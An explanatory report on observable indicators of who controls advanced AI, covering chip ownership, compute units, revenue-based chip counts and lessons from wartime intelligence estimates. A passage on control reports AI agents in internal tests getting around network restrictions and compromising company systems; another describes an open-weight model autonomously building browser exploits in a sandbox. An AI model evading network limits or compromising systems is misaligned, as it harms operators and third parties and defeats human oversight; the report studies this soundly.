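# Observable indicators of who controls advanced AI capabilities

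## What it means to control an AI capability

Control over an AI capability is the practical ability to decide who, if anyone, uses it and for what. A capability is something a trained AI system can do, such as writing software, designing proteins or breaking into computers. A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train and run the most capable systems on very large numbers of specialized chips. Several parties usually share control of such a system, and much of the evidence about who holds which part is secret. Analysts therefore use observable indicators, also called proxies, such as chip sales or building permits, to estimate what they can't observe directly.

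### The layers of control

Several parties handle a chip before it is used, and each has some influence over what happens to it next. There are few chipmakers, and they decide whom to supply. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. These shares give the two companies leverage over future supply, but a chipmaker has much less influence over what runs on a chip once it has shipped.

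The chip owner holds legal title to the chips and can use, lease or sell them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute (the computing capacity of these chips), according to Stead and Hobbs, but "control" overstates their position because all three rent much of that capacity to other companies. The data center operator runs the building, including its power, cooling and network, and can physically switch the machines off. The owner and operator are often, but not always, the same company.

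The chip user is whoever runs research, training or products on the chips. Many users rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on, according to Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry.

Control of a model is separate from control of the chips it runs on. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A developer can keep the weights to itself, place them with a cloud company that serves the model to customers, or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Someone also has to decide whether to release a new model, which customers get it, and which requests it refuses. Legal authority can affect any of this. Governments license exports and can seize property in their territory, and courts enforce contracts between the other parties.

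### An invented case in four countries

It can be unclear who controls an AI capability. Suppose a pension fund in one country buys 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips as an investment and places them with an operator in a second country, where electricity is cheap. A developer in a third country rents the whole cluster for three years to run a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The chips contain technology from a fourth country, whose export law applies wherever they go and can forbid particular companies from using them.

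The fund legally owns the chips, so a table of chip owners would list it. Until the lease ends, though, it can do little except collect the rent, and it may not know what the model does. The operator can cut the power immediately, but it would face a lawsuit. The developer chooses the customers, tasks and safeguards, so it comes closest to control in the ordinary sense, but others can take away the hardware it depends on. The exporting government can bar the developer from using the chips, and a fund or operator that hopes to buy more will probably comply, but the government cannot make the model do anything. The operator's own government can seize the building, and the disks inside may hold a copy of the weights.

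Most of these are powers to stop the model. While the lease runs, only the developer can direct it toward a purpose. If the developer lost the cluster, it could move the weights to other chips, so how much a power to stop the model matters depends on how easily the developer can find those chips. If the developer publishes the weights, the fund, the operator and the governments keep all their powers over the 50,000 chips, but none of them can withdraw the capability.

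There is a similar division across the industry. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argues that no structure connects them: companies build and decide, outside evaluators can check and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

### Why the question matters

One reason to ask who controls advanced AI capabilities is the fear that too few people will. Stead and Hobbs define power, following the sociologist Max Weber, as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to severely disempower most people and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or undo it.

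80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a careers-advice nonprofit, explains how this might happen. Large undertakings have always needed many people, and the organizers had to persuade them that the project was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. An organization with a large AI workforce would need far fewer people, so a handful at the top could do much more without anyone else's agreement. If AI also takes over AI research, the leading developer might get far ahead of its rivals. The profile also notes that this feedback loop might die out, rivals might catch up, and competition might keep giving ordinary customers better models. Which forces are stronger is partly an empirical question, and the distribution of chips, weights and access is some of the best evidence.

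Others fear that control will spread too widely. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, against the Firefox browser. Software makers often publish a security fix some time before it reaches users. The model used such fixes to find the underlying flaws, then built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each and without human input. The experiment ran in an offline sandbox, and the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. Still, no company can now revoke access to GLM 5.3. A developer's exclusive hold on a capability also tends not to last. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January.

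Publishing a model's weights breaks up concentrated control of a capability, but the weights can't be recalled afterward. Restricting access keeps recall possible and leaves the capability with fewer people. Anyone choosing between these options needs to know who has the capability now.

### Compute and its units

Chips are physical, expensive and of few kinds, which makes compute the natural place to start counting. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip:

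H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100)

An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers in a low-precision format that suffices for much AI work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion such operations per second. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is roughly 2.3 times as high, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure for chips that lack 8-bit arithmetic.

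The fund's 50,000 H200 chips count as 50,000 H100e, the same as 50,000 H100s, because the two chips have the same peak speed. But buyers would pay more for the H200s, which have more memory and higher memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. It matters a great deal in inference, the running of a trained model, because the chip has to fetch the weights repeatedly as it produces an answer, and it runs far below its peak speed when it is waiting for data.

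The connections between chips matter too. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that accounts for both memory and communication between chips. According to *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), Li's index rates Nvidia's newer GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100 on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks on its own. The GB300 has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so a count in H100e understates its performance on this work about tenfold. Wiring accounts for some of the gap, since chips of the same generation each do about 1.9 times as much work in groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

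Software and storage can also change how much output the same chips produce. Nexithon Technologies also describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius, in which an eight-chip server produced 3.7 times as much output per chip-hour once it could reuse saved context instead of recomputing it. The server's H100e count was the same in both runs. WEKA and Nebius both have a commercial interest in the result, so the exact multiple is somewhat suspect.

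These errors do not cancel out over time. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that theoretical performance may not match usefulness for large training runs. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* adds that as chip designs diverge, they differ even in what counts as "one operation". People still use the unit because anyone can calculate it from a specification sheet and a chip count. It is reasonably safe for comparing two owners of similar chips in the same year, but much less so for comparing Huawei's fleet with Google's, or 2023 with 2026.

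Often the only public figure about a site is its electrical power. IT power is the peak electrical power of a data center's servers and network, excluding cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's model assumes 1,453 watts of IT power for each H100 or H200, so the fund's cluster needs about 73 megawatts. The same 73 megawatts of GB200 chips, at 2,090 watts and 2.53 H100e each, would provide about 88,000 H100e instead of 50,000, so a power figure is hard to interpret without knowing the chip generation. Companies also don't always specify which kind of power they mean. A whole facility can draw 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power, and when OpenAI disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, Epoch AI assigned a 10% chance that the company meant facility power.

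### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presented a dataset of who owns the world's AI chips. Five months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced a companion dataset of who uses them. The two datasets can list the same chip under different companies.

Ownership and use are both hard to define precisely. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, and may credit a technology company with chips that it holds jointly with outside investors or has pledged as collateral for a loan. The pension fund in the example might not be counted at all. Use is hard to assign when customers reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the clouds of larger companies. The developer earns money from the chips that serve those customers but may be unable to move them to its own research. Epoch AI estimates that including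 or excluding these chips could change a developer's total by around 10–25%.

The distinction affects who appears to be ahead. A company like Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its search and advertising products, and outside customers, so its total number of chips is a poor guide to how many the laboratory can use. As the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* indicates, most AI computing capacity worldwide is used for something other than frontier AI.

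Location is a third, separate factor. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, but remote access (using chips over a network) means that the people using a chip may be in another country.

### Why direct data are missing

Companies could settle much of this by publishing the information, but they have reasons not to. Rivals, and suppliers negotiating a price, would like to know how much compute a developer has, because it indicates how large a model the developer can train next and how many customers it can serve. Leases are private contracts, and the clauses that matter most here, on who may terminate and when, are usually confidential. Governments classify military and intelligence uses. Large companies can report their AI work as part of a bigger line of business, where outsiders cannot separate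 it.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. Epoch AI's ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because the parent companies do not reveal how they divide their chips. The best available figure for Anthropic came from a leaked memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity. Even Nvidia's annual report, a compulsory filing, does not name the "one AI research and deployment company" whose cloud purchases it credits with a meaningful amount of revenue, though Epoch AI points out that OpenAI describes itself in those words.

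Developers can be just as secretive about their models. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40% of top models. Chinese owners of AI supercomputers may also have become more secretive, though *Trends in AI Supercomputers* says this has not reduced its coverage. According to 80,000 Hours, companies already deploy some models without releasing them publicly.

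### From possessions to decisions

The central difficulty of the subject is that most indicators measure inputs or possessions, whereas control is about decisions. Even full disclosure of every chip and lease would not fully show who makes those decisions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a demanding standard for control. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop the system while stopping still helps. They separate technical control, which means someone can monitor and halt the system, from institutional control, which means someone has the information, authority, independence and time to do so. Their account of an episode at OpenAI illustrates how a company can possess a system without fully controlling it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions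 and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face's. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A count of OpenAI's chips in June would not have shown whether the engineers understood the problem.

An outsider also has trouble telling whether an unused power is real. The operator in the example may have a contractual right to cut off the developer but never dare to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore treat a stop authority as only a claim if nobody has used or tested it.

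The available indicators reach different layers:

| Indicator | Layer it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments and sales | Making and owning chips | Who rents the chips, and for what |
| Data center permits and satellite images | Operating the data center | Whose work runs inside |
| Energy contracts and grid filings | Operating the data center, sometimes before it opens | Which chips will arrive, and for whom |
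| Cloud market shares and reported spending | Renting capacity | How the user divides it between research and customers |
| Contracts and legal powers | Legal authority, including rights to withdraw chips or access | Whether the holder would act |
| Movements of researchers | None directly; they bear on who can train new weights | What the researchers work on |
| Model releases | Holding weights, and deciding on release | Models a developer keeps to itself |

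Contracts and releases are the indicators most closely tied to decisions. A release shows a choice someone has made, unlike a contract, which only sets out the choices someone is entitled to make.

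## What intelligence cases teach about indirect evidence

Intelligence services have long estimated hidden capabilities from the traces they leave. Their old estimates are worth studying because they could often be checked later against captured records, aerial photographs or inspectors' findings. Estimates of AI companies' chips and contracts have rarely been checked this way so far. Some intelligence analysts came within a few percent of the truth using very little evidence, while others were badly wrong despite having much more.

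### Serial numbers on German tanks

In early 1943, American analysts at the embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) explains that spies and prisoners had supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for any output figure at any factory, and usually settled on whatever seemed reasonable.

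Serial numbers offered a way around this. Suppose an army numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its enemy captures k of them at random. If m is the highest number among the captured tanks, the estimate of the total, N, is:

N = m + m/k − 1

The total number of tanks can be estimated from captured serial numbers by taking the highest number, adding that number divided by the sample size, and subtracting one. According to *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024), this is the best linear unbiased estimator, so on average it is neither too high nor too low. With five captured tanks numbered 23, 61, 88, 112 and 140, it gives 140 + 28 − 1 = 167. The 135 uncaptured numbers below 140 fall into five gaps averaging 27, and the formula adds one more average gap above the highest number. If the true total is 167, the standard error is about 28 tanks with a sample of five and about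 3 with a sample of fifty.

The real tanks were less convenient. The Germans gave each manufacturer its own bands of numbers and started each new model at a fresh hundred, which left many numbers unused. The analysts noticed that 42% of the Mark II chassis numbers in their sample fell in the first quarter of a block of a hundred, and only 10% in the last quarter. They used this pattern to estimate how many numbers the Germans had skipped. After the war, Ruggles and Brodie could compare the results with the records of the German armaments ministry:

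| Tanks per month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for the first month and 4% too low for the last, while conventional intelligence estimates were between four and nine times too high. The comparison somewhat favors the serial-number method, because the conventional estimates date from August 1942 and the serial-number analysts worked later, with more captured material. But that advantage can't explain most of a gap that large.

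The method could go wrong when analysts counted parts instead of finished weapons. Component numbers implied that Germany had made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, but its factories probably finished no more than 6,000 because they lacked sheet metal. Yet a similar inference had worked well for the Panther tank. The tires on one captured Panther carried the numbers of the molds used to make them. The highest number on about 20 tires from one maker was 77, which suggested that the maker had about 80 molds. Analysts made similar estimates for the other makers and used British manufacturers' advice on how fast a mold could work. They estimated production at 270 Panthers a month in February 1944, close to the actual figure of 276.

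The supply of a part is a good guide to the output of finished products only if it limits production, and the analysts could not have known that sheet metal had become the limit for the V-1. People who estimate AI chip output from supplies of memory or packaging risk the same error if something else limits production.

### A photograph of a power control room

Analysts could not rely on captured equipment to study Soviet nuclear plants, which were deep inside a closed country. In 1949 the American secretary of state refused a proposal to fly a bomber from Iran across the Urals and ditch it in the Barents Sea, according to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*. The agency instead tried to estimate each plant's output of bomb material from its electricity supply, because output was directly proportional to the power consumed.

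Lowenhaupt recounts in *The Decryption of a Picture* how Charles Reeves, a colleague who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, came across a useful photograph in August 1958. It appeared in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine, and showed the control room for the Urals power grid. A large board on the wall showed the power stations and the lines between them. The censors had taped over the names and meters but left the pattern of connections visible.

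Reeves recognized one panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm because a Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of its lines. He identified others by counting what looked like generators, since a British delegation had visited two of the stations and noted how many each had. He then checked the layout against published construction figures. One book put the length of a new line "to Sverdlovsk" at 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad from the station where the line began and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant. Altogether he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, along with reports from returning prisoners of war and pictures from camera balloons.

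In April 1959 Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and the pictures showed his figure was about 10% too high. Clouds hid the plutonium complex at Kyshtym, so the flight provided no check on his estimate of 150 megawatts there.

Power estimates, however precise, also could not show what a site was for. Reeves found that another closed site, farther north, used up to 100 megawatts, but he could not tell from this that it made and stored nuclear weapons. Power consumption was a good measure of the enrichment plant because the CIA already knew what happened there.

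### The missile gap

The tank analysts and Reeves had counted physical things, but American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s depended much more on a theory of what Soviet leaders wanted. The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959) forecast 140–200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. According to its foreword, the judgment about Soviet goals was the critical feature of the estimate and rested partly on calculations of how many missiles Soviet planners would need.

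The Americans had solid evidence about the missile itself. In a briefing note of February 1961, part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the senior analyst Sherman Kent explained that monitoring and photographs of the test site had revealed the missile's range, its propulsion and the likely weight of its nosecone. But the argument was about how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, which the test firings did not show.

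In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a reconnaissance satellite, and analysts could begin looking for launch sites across the Soviet Union. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the estimate of that September, reports the first positive identification of deployment complexes. The Air Force dissented from both estimates:

| Missiles ready on launchers | Majority, 1959 | Air Force, 1959 | Majority, September 1961 | Air Force, September 1961 |
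|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 | about 50 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 |

The true number in 1961 seems to have been in single figures. By October 1963 American intelligence counted 105–120 operational launchers, within the range the majority had forecast two years before. The photographs changed the analysts' view of where the missiles were, as well as the total. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places the analysts had never suspected, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty. The new evidence barely changed the estimate of 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles.

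The 1959 forecast was wrong mainly about a Soviet decision that counting factories would not have revealed. The Soviet Union had the industry to build a large force, as everyone on the Board agreed. But according to the 1961 estimate, its leaders had probably chosen in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one.

Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength", according to the 1961 estimate. Some Americans also had an interest in believing the Soviet force was large. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the previous year's estimates for mid-1961 as 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force, which operated most of the American weapons that would answer a Soviet missile force. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from an estimate, though it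 doesn't prove bad faith.

### Aluminum tubes in Iraq

In 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized en route. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely bodies for 81-millimeter artillery rockets. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that rockets were the best explanation and that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons program after 1991.

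The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq (2005) examines how most agencies misjudged the purpose of Iraq's aluminum tubes. All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts treated that as evidence that Iraq intended to use them in one. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's rocket specialists called the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges, yet the two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

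Analysts also treated uninformative facts as support. They thought prices of up to $17.50 were suspiciously high for a rocket tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for one with looser tolerances. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

The agencies had some reason for their suspicion. Before the 1991 Gulf War they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program, and they did not want Iraq to fool them again. The WMD Commission considers their starting hypothesis reasonable but faults them for coming to hold it so firmly that almost no evidence could count against it.

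### Diagnosticity and the likelihood ratio

An observation is diagnostic if it helps to tell one hypothesis from another. The likelihood ratio measures how much it helps:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if hypothesis A is true ÷ probability of the same observation if hypothesis B is true

A ratio of 10 favors A strongly, a ratio of 0.1 favors B just as strongly, and a ratio of 1 means that the observation is useless for choosing between them, however alarming it looks. To update a belief, multiply the old odds by the ratio:

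New odds of A against B = old odds × likelihood ratio

An example with invented numbers shows where the reasoning about the tubes failed. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that the tubes are for centrifuges. Tests then show that they could work as rotors. This result is certain if Iraq chose the tubes for centrifuges, and perhaps 80% likely if it chose them for rockets, which also need a strong, light alloy. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so the odds rise to 5 to 1, or about 83%. Although the tubes could work as rotors, the analyst has learned almost nothing about what Iraq wanted them for.

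Next, the analyst compares the tubes with the 1996 rockets. Suppose tubes usable as rotors would exactly match those rockets 4% of the time if Iraq had bought them for centrifuges and 80% of the time if it had bought them for rockets. The ratio is 0.04 ÷ 0.8 = 0.05, so the odds fall from 5 to 1 in favor of centrifuges to 4 to 1 against, a 20% probability. An analyst who had started at 90% would end at 36%. People can reasonably disagree about the starting odds, but it is hard to choose sensible numbers that make the exact match matter less than the spin tests.

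Likelihood ratios also make the cover story easier to judge. Iraq would probably have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not that was true, so the statement has a ratio near 1. The CIA could justifiably ignore the statement but not count it as support for centrifuges.

### A silence in the physics journals

A lack of publications can also be evidence. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov tried to keep up with research on uranium. Foreign journals had regularly published papers on the subject before the war, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, but he noticed that they had stopped. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. In April 1942, he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

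Flerov was right. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a group of physicists had tried to restrict publication on chain reactions as early as the spring of 1939, and by 1942 American physicists were withholding such papers as a matter of policy. But the silence was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. Rudolf Peierls, reviewing a history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, notes that Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists were doing other war work. An American reading Soviet journals could have wrongly drawn the same conclusion about the Soviets.

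If the physicists' silence on fission was 95% likely given a secret bomb project and 50% likely given that they had merely moved to radar and other war work, its likelihood ratio was only about 2. Flerov could have learned more by checking whether the same people still published on other subjects.

Stalin's government already had much better evidence. The British MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), the historian explains that nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after separate information about German work arrived. Peierls doubts that Flerov's letter would have been enough by itself.

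### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed an eight-step procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses for avoiding mistakes like the one over the tubes. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986, describes the procedure.

The analyst begins by listing the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities alone. Next comes a list of the evidence and arguments, including assumptions. The analyst puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and works out how well each item fits every hypothesis. For the tubes, part of the table might look like this:

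| Evidence | If for centrifuges | If for rockets | Use in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tubes can work as rotors | Expected | Quite likely | Very little |
| They match the 1996 rockets exactly | An odd coincidence | Expected | A great deal |
| The tolerances are unusually tight | Odd, since Iraq had used tighter ones for centrifuges | Odd, but common when inexperienced engineers copy a design | Little |
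| Iraq says they are for rockets | Expected, as a cover story | Expected | None |

In the fourth step, the analyst revises the table and deletes evidence with no diagnostic value. The analyst then draws tentative conclusions by trying to disprove the hypotheses, ranking highest the one with the least evidence against it. Next, the analyst checks how far the result depends on a few critical items, any of which might be wrong or planted. In the final two steps, the analyst reports the likelihood of all the hypotheses, not only the most likely one, and names future observations that would show events taking a different course.

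A table like this can't include a hypothesis that nobody thought of, and people can fill in the cells to support the conclusion they prefer. Dhami et al. (2019) tested the method on intelligence analysts and found only mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. The extra column may be the method's most useful feature, because it makes an analyst consider how likely the evidence would be if the favored theory were false.

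### Five tests for an indicator

The cases suggest five questions to ask of any indicator of who controls AI.

An analyst should ask whether an indicator measures control or something else. V-1 components were not finished bombs, and being able to build missiles was not the same as deciding to build them. An indicator of something else can still be useful, but the analyst then needs a reason to believe it is correlated with control, and should say what would break that correlation.

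Reeves gave a range for his estimate before the U-2 flew, so others could check both his figure and his confidence. A common form is the 90% credible interval, a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. About nine in ten such intervals should contain it. The missile forecast for mid-1961 was also a range, but it described the disagreement among agencies that shared the same assumptions, and the true value was far outside it. Errors can also be mostly in one direction. In Ruggles and Brodie's comparison of seven types of equipment, all the large errors were underestimates. Estimates of assault guns were 71% too low in 1942 and 62% too low in 1943, largely because collectors in the field preferred tanks and neglected to record assault guns.

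Indirect indicators can lag what they measure by weeks or by more than a year. By January 1945, the analysts in London could estimate Panther production for the previous November from the gearbox numbers of one or two new tanks. For V-2 rockets, the delay was about two weeks. Their main report on German trucks came out in April 1944 but covered only the period up to the end of 1942. That 16-month delay was acceptable for an industry that changed slowly, but it would matter much more in AI, where computing capacity can more than double in a year.

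Indirect evidence is more informative when it is hard to fake. The Germans replaced manufacturers' names on tanks with secret codes after 1940, but they needed orderly serial numbers to manage spare parts, so scrambling those would have hurt their own army. They also hid the manufacturers imperfectly. One Krupp factory filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code in its place, and inspectors at other factories kept using the same personal stamps. The Soviet Union, by contrast, gave up almost nothing by boasting falsely about its missiles. Evidence that is easy to fake is nearly as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, which pushes the likelihood ratio toward 1.

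Reports provide less evidence when they share a source. Five independent reports with a likelihood ratio of 2 each multiply the odds by 32, but if all five repeat one source, they multiply the odds by only 2. The WMD Commission found that nearly all the American information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. It also found that daily reports to the president seemed to confirm one another even when they had the same origin. More frequent observation can create a similar illusion. According to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, an apparent increase in Iraqi chemical weapons activity came from more frequent surveillance flights, which produced more photographs of the same thing.

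Independent evidence helps only if someone is willing to use it. The serial numbers on German assault guns had shown the true level of production and contradicted the tank analysts' figures, but nobody adopted the serial-number estimates.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Much of today's evidence about AI comes from companies that gain by being thought large. A developer that seems to have enormous computing capacity may find it easier to raise money, recruit researchers and reassure customers. A cloud company may want investors to believe that its new buildings are already full. The Germans did not put serial numbers on their tanks to impress the Allies, and Soviet censors tried to hide the Urals grid. The Soviet missile boasts are a closer parallel, though AI companies really are building on a vast scale, which makes their claims harder to dismiss.

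The same companies also have reasons for secrecy, so the bias is uneven. They can announce a project's total size without disclosing how much of it is running, who has priority, or who can cancel the contract. An announced gigawatt might be a working data center, a half-finished one, or an option on land. If a dozen news outlets repeat the announcement, there is still only one source. If investors start ranking companies by gigawatts, companies will make more of these announcements.

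The question was also easier in the earlier cases. The Allies had to estimate how many tanks Germany had built, but they already knew that Germany commanded them. Even a perfect count of AI chips, such as those in the pension fund's cluster, would not show who controls them.

A company's statement against its own interest deserves more weight than a boast, since the company has less reason to invent it. But an analyst has to work out what that interest is. A developer that complains about a lack of chips may be admitting a weakness, or it may be telling investors how much demand it has.

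## Counting AI chips and their owners

Nobody publishes a register of the world's AI chips, and outsiders lack the sample of serial numbers that the tank analysts had, so they start from chipmakers' revenue. Listed companies have to report revenue every quarter, auditors check the annual figures, and executives who inflate them can go to prison, so revenue is much harder to fake than announced power capacity. Analysts use it to estimate how many chips each chipmaker has sold, check the result against the supply of scarce parts, assign the chips to buyers, and convert the counts to H100 equivalents (H100e).

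Epoch AI publishes its results in two datasets. AI Chip Sales covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. AI Chip Owners divides most of these chips among the companies that bought them. Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from data center "compute", which is mostly AI chips and the servers around them, but it rarely discloses how many chips it has sold. Analysts have to infer the number:

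Chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × share from one chip model ÷ average price

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the Chip Sales dataset contains most of the inputs for a simple example. In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of such revenue comes from hardware, and the rest from software and cloud services. About 80% came from the H100 and H200, which make up the Hopper generation. Press reports and analysts' estimates suggest an average price of $25,000–32,000. The margin of five percentage points around the Hopper share is invented:

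| Input | Lowest count | Central | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute revenue | $102.3 billion | $102.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| Hardware share | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Hopper share | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Average price | $32,000 | $28,200 | $25,000 |
| Chips sold | 2.3 million | 2.8 million | 3.4 million |

The lowest and highest counts require every input to be wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. Epoch AI therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If each range above is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the total is about 2.4–3.2 million chips. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2024 is about 2.7 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price. This count needs no conversion to H100e, but a count of the next generation, Blackwell, which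 includes the GB200, would.

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October. He counted each Blackwell package as two chips because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the comparable figure is 3 million. Epoch AI's model had produced estimates of 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Measured in H100 equivalents, its total was about 7% too low. That is a good result for an outsider, but Epoch AI had already used Huang's Hopper figures to adjust its price range, which made the test a little easier.

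Google's chips are harder to count because they have no market price. Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their production. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12–13 billion on them in 2025, and works out the price from Broadcom's costs:

Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI considers margins of 50%, 60% and 65% all plausible. At those margins, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000, $2,500 or about $2,860. Epoch AI also has to guess which generations of chip Google was buying, which affects its estimate of computing power much more than its estimate of the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision that raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5% and their computing power by 36%, mainly because it now thought the newer chips had arrived sooner.

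The worst known error was in an estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In early January 2026, Epoch AI put the number at 2.5 million, largely by extrapolating from two big data centers. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The difference equals about 730,000 H100e, more than the entire holdings of xAI, the AI developer now part of SpaceX.

### A check from packaging and memory

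An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two on a common base. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that one firm (TSMC) does close to 90% of the packaging and that three (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make essentially all of the memory. Because there are so few suppliers, an analyst can estimate the total supply of these parts and check whether it would have been enough for the estimated number of chips.

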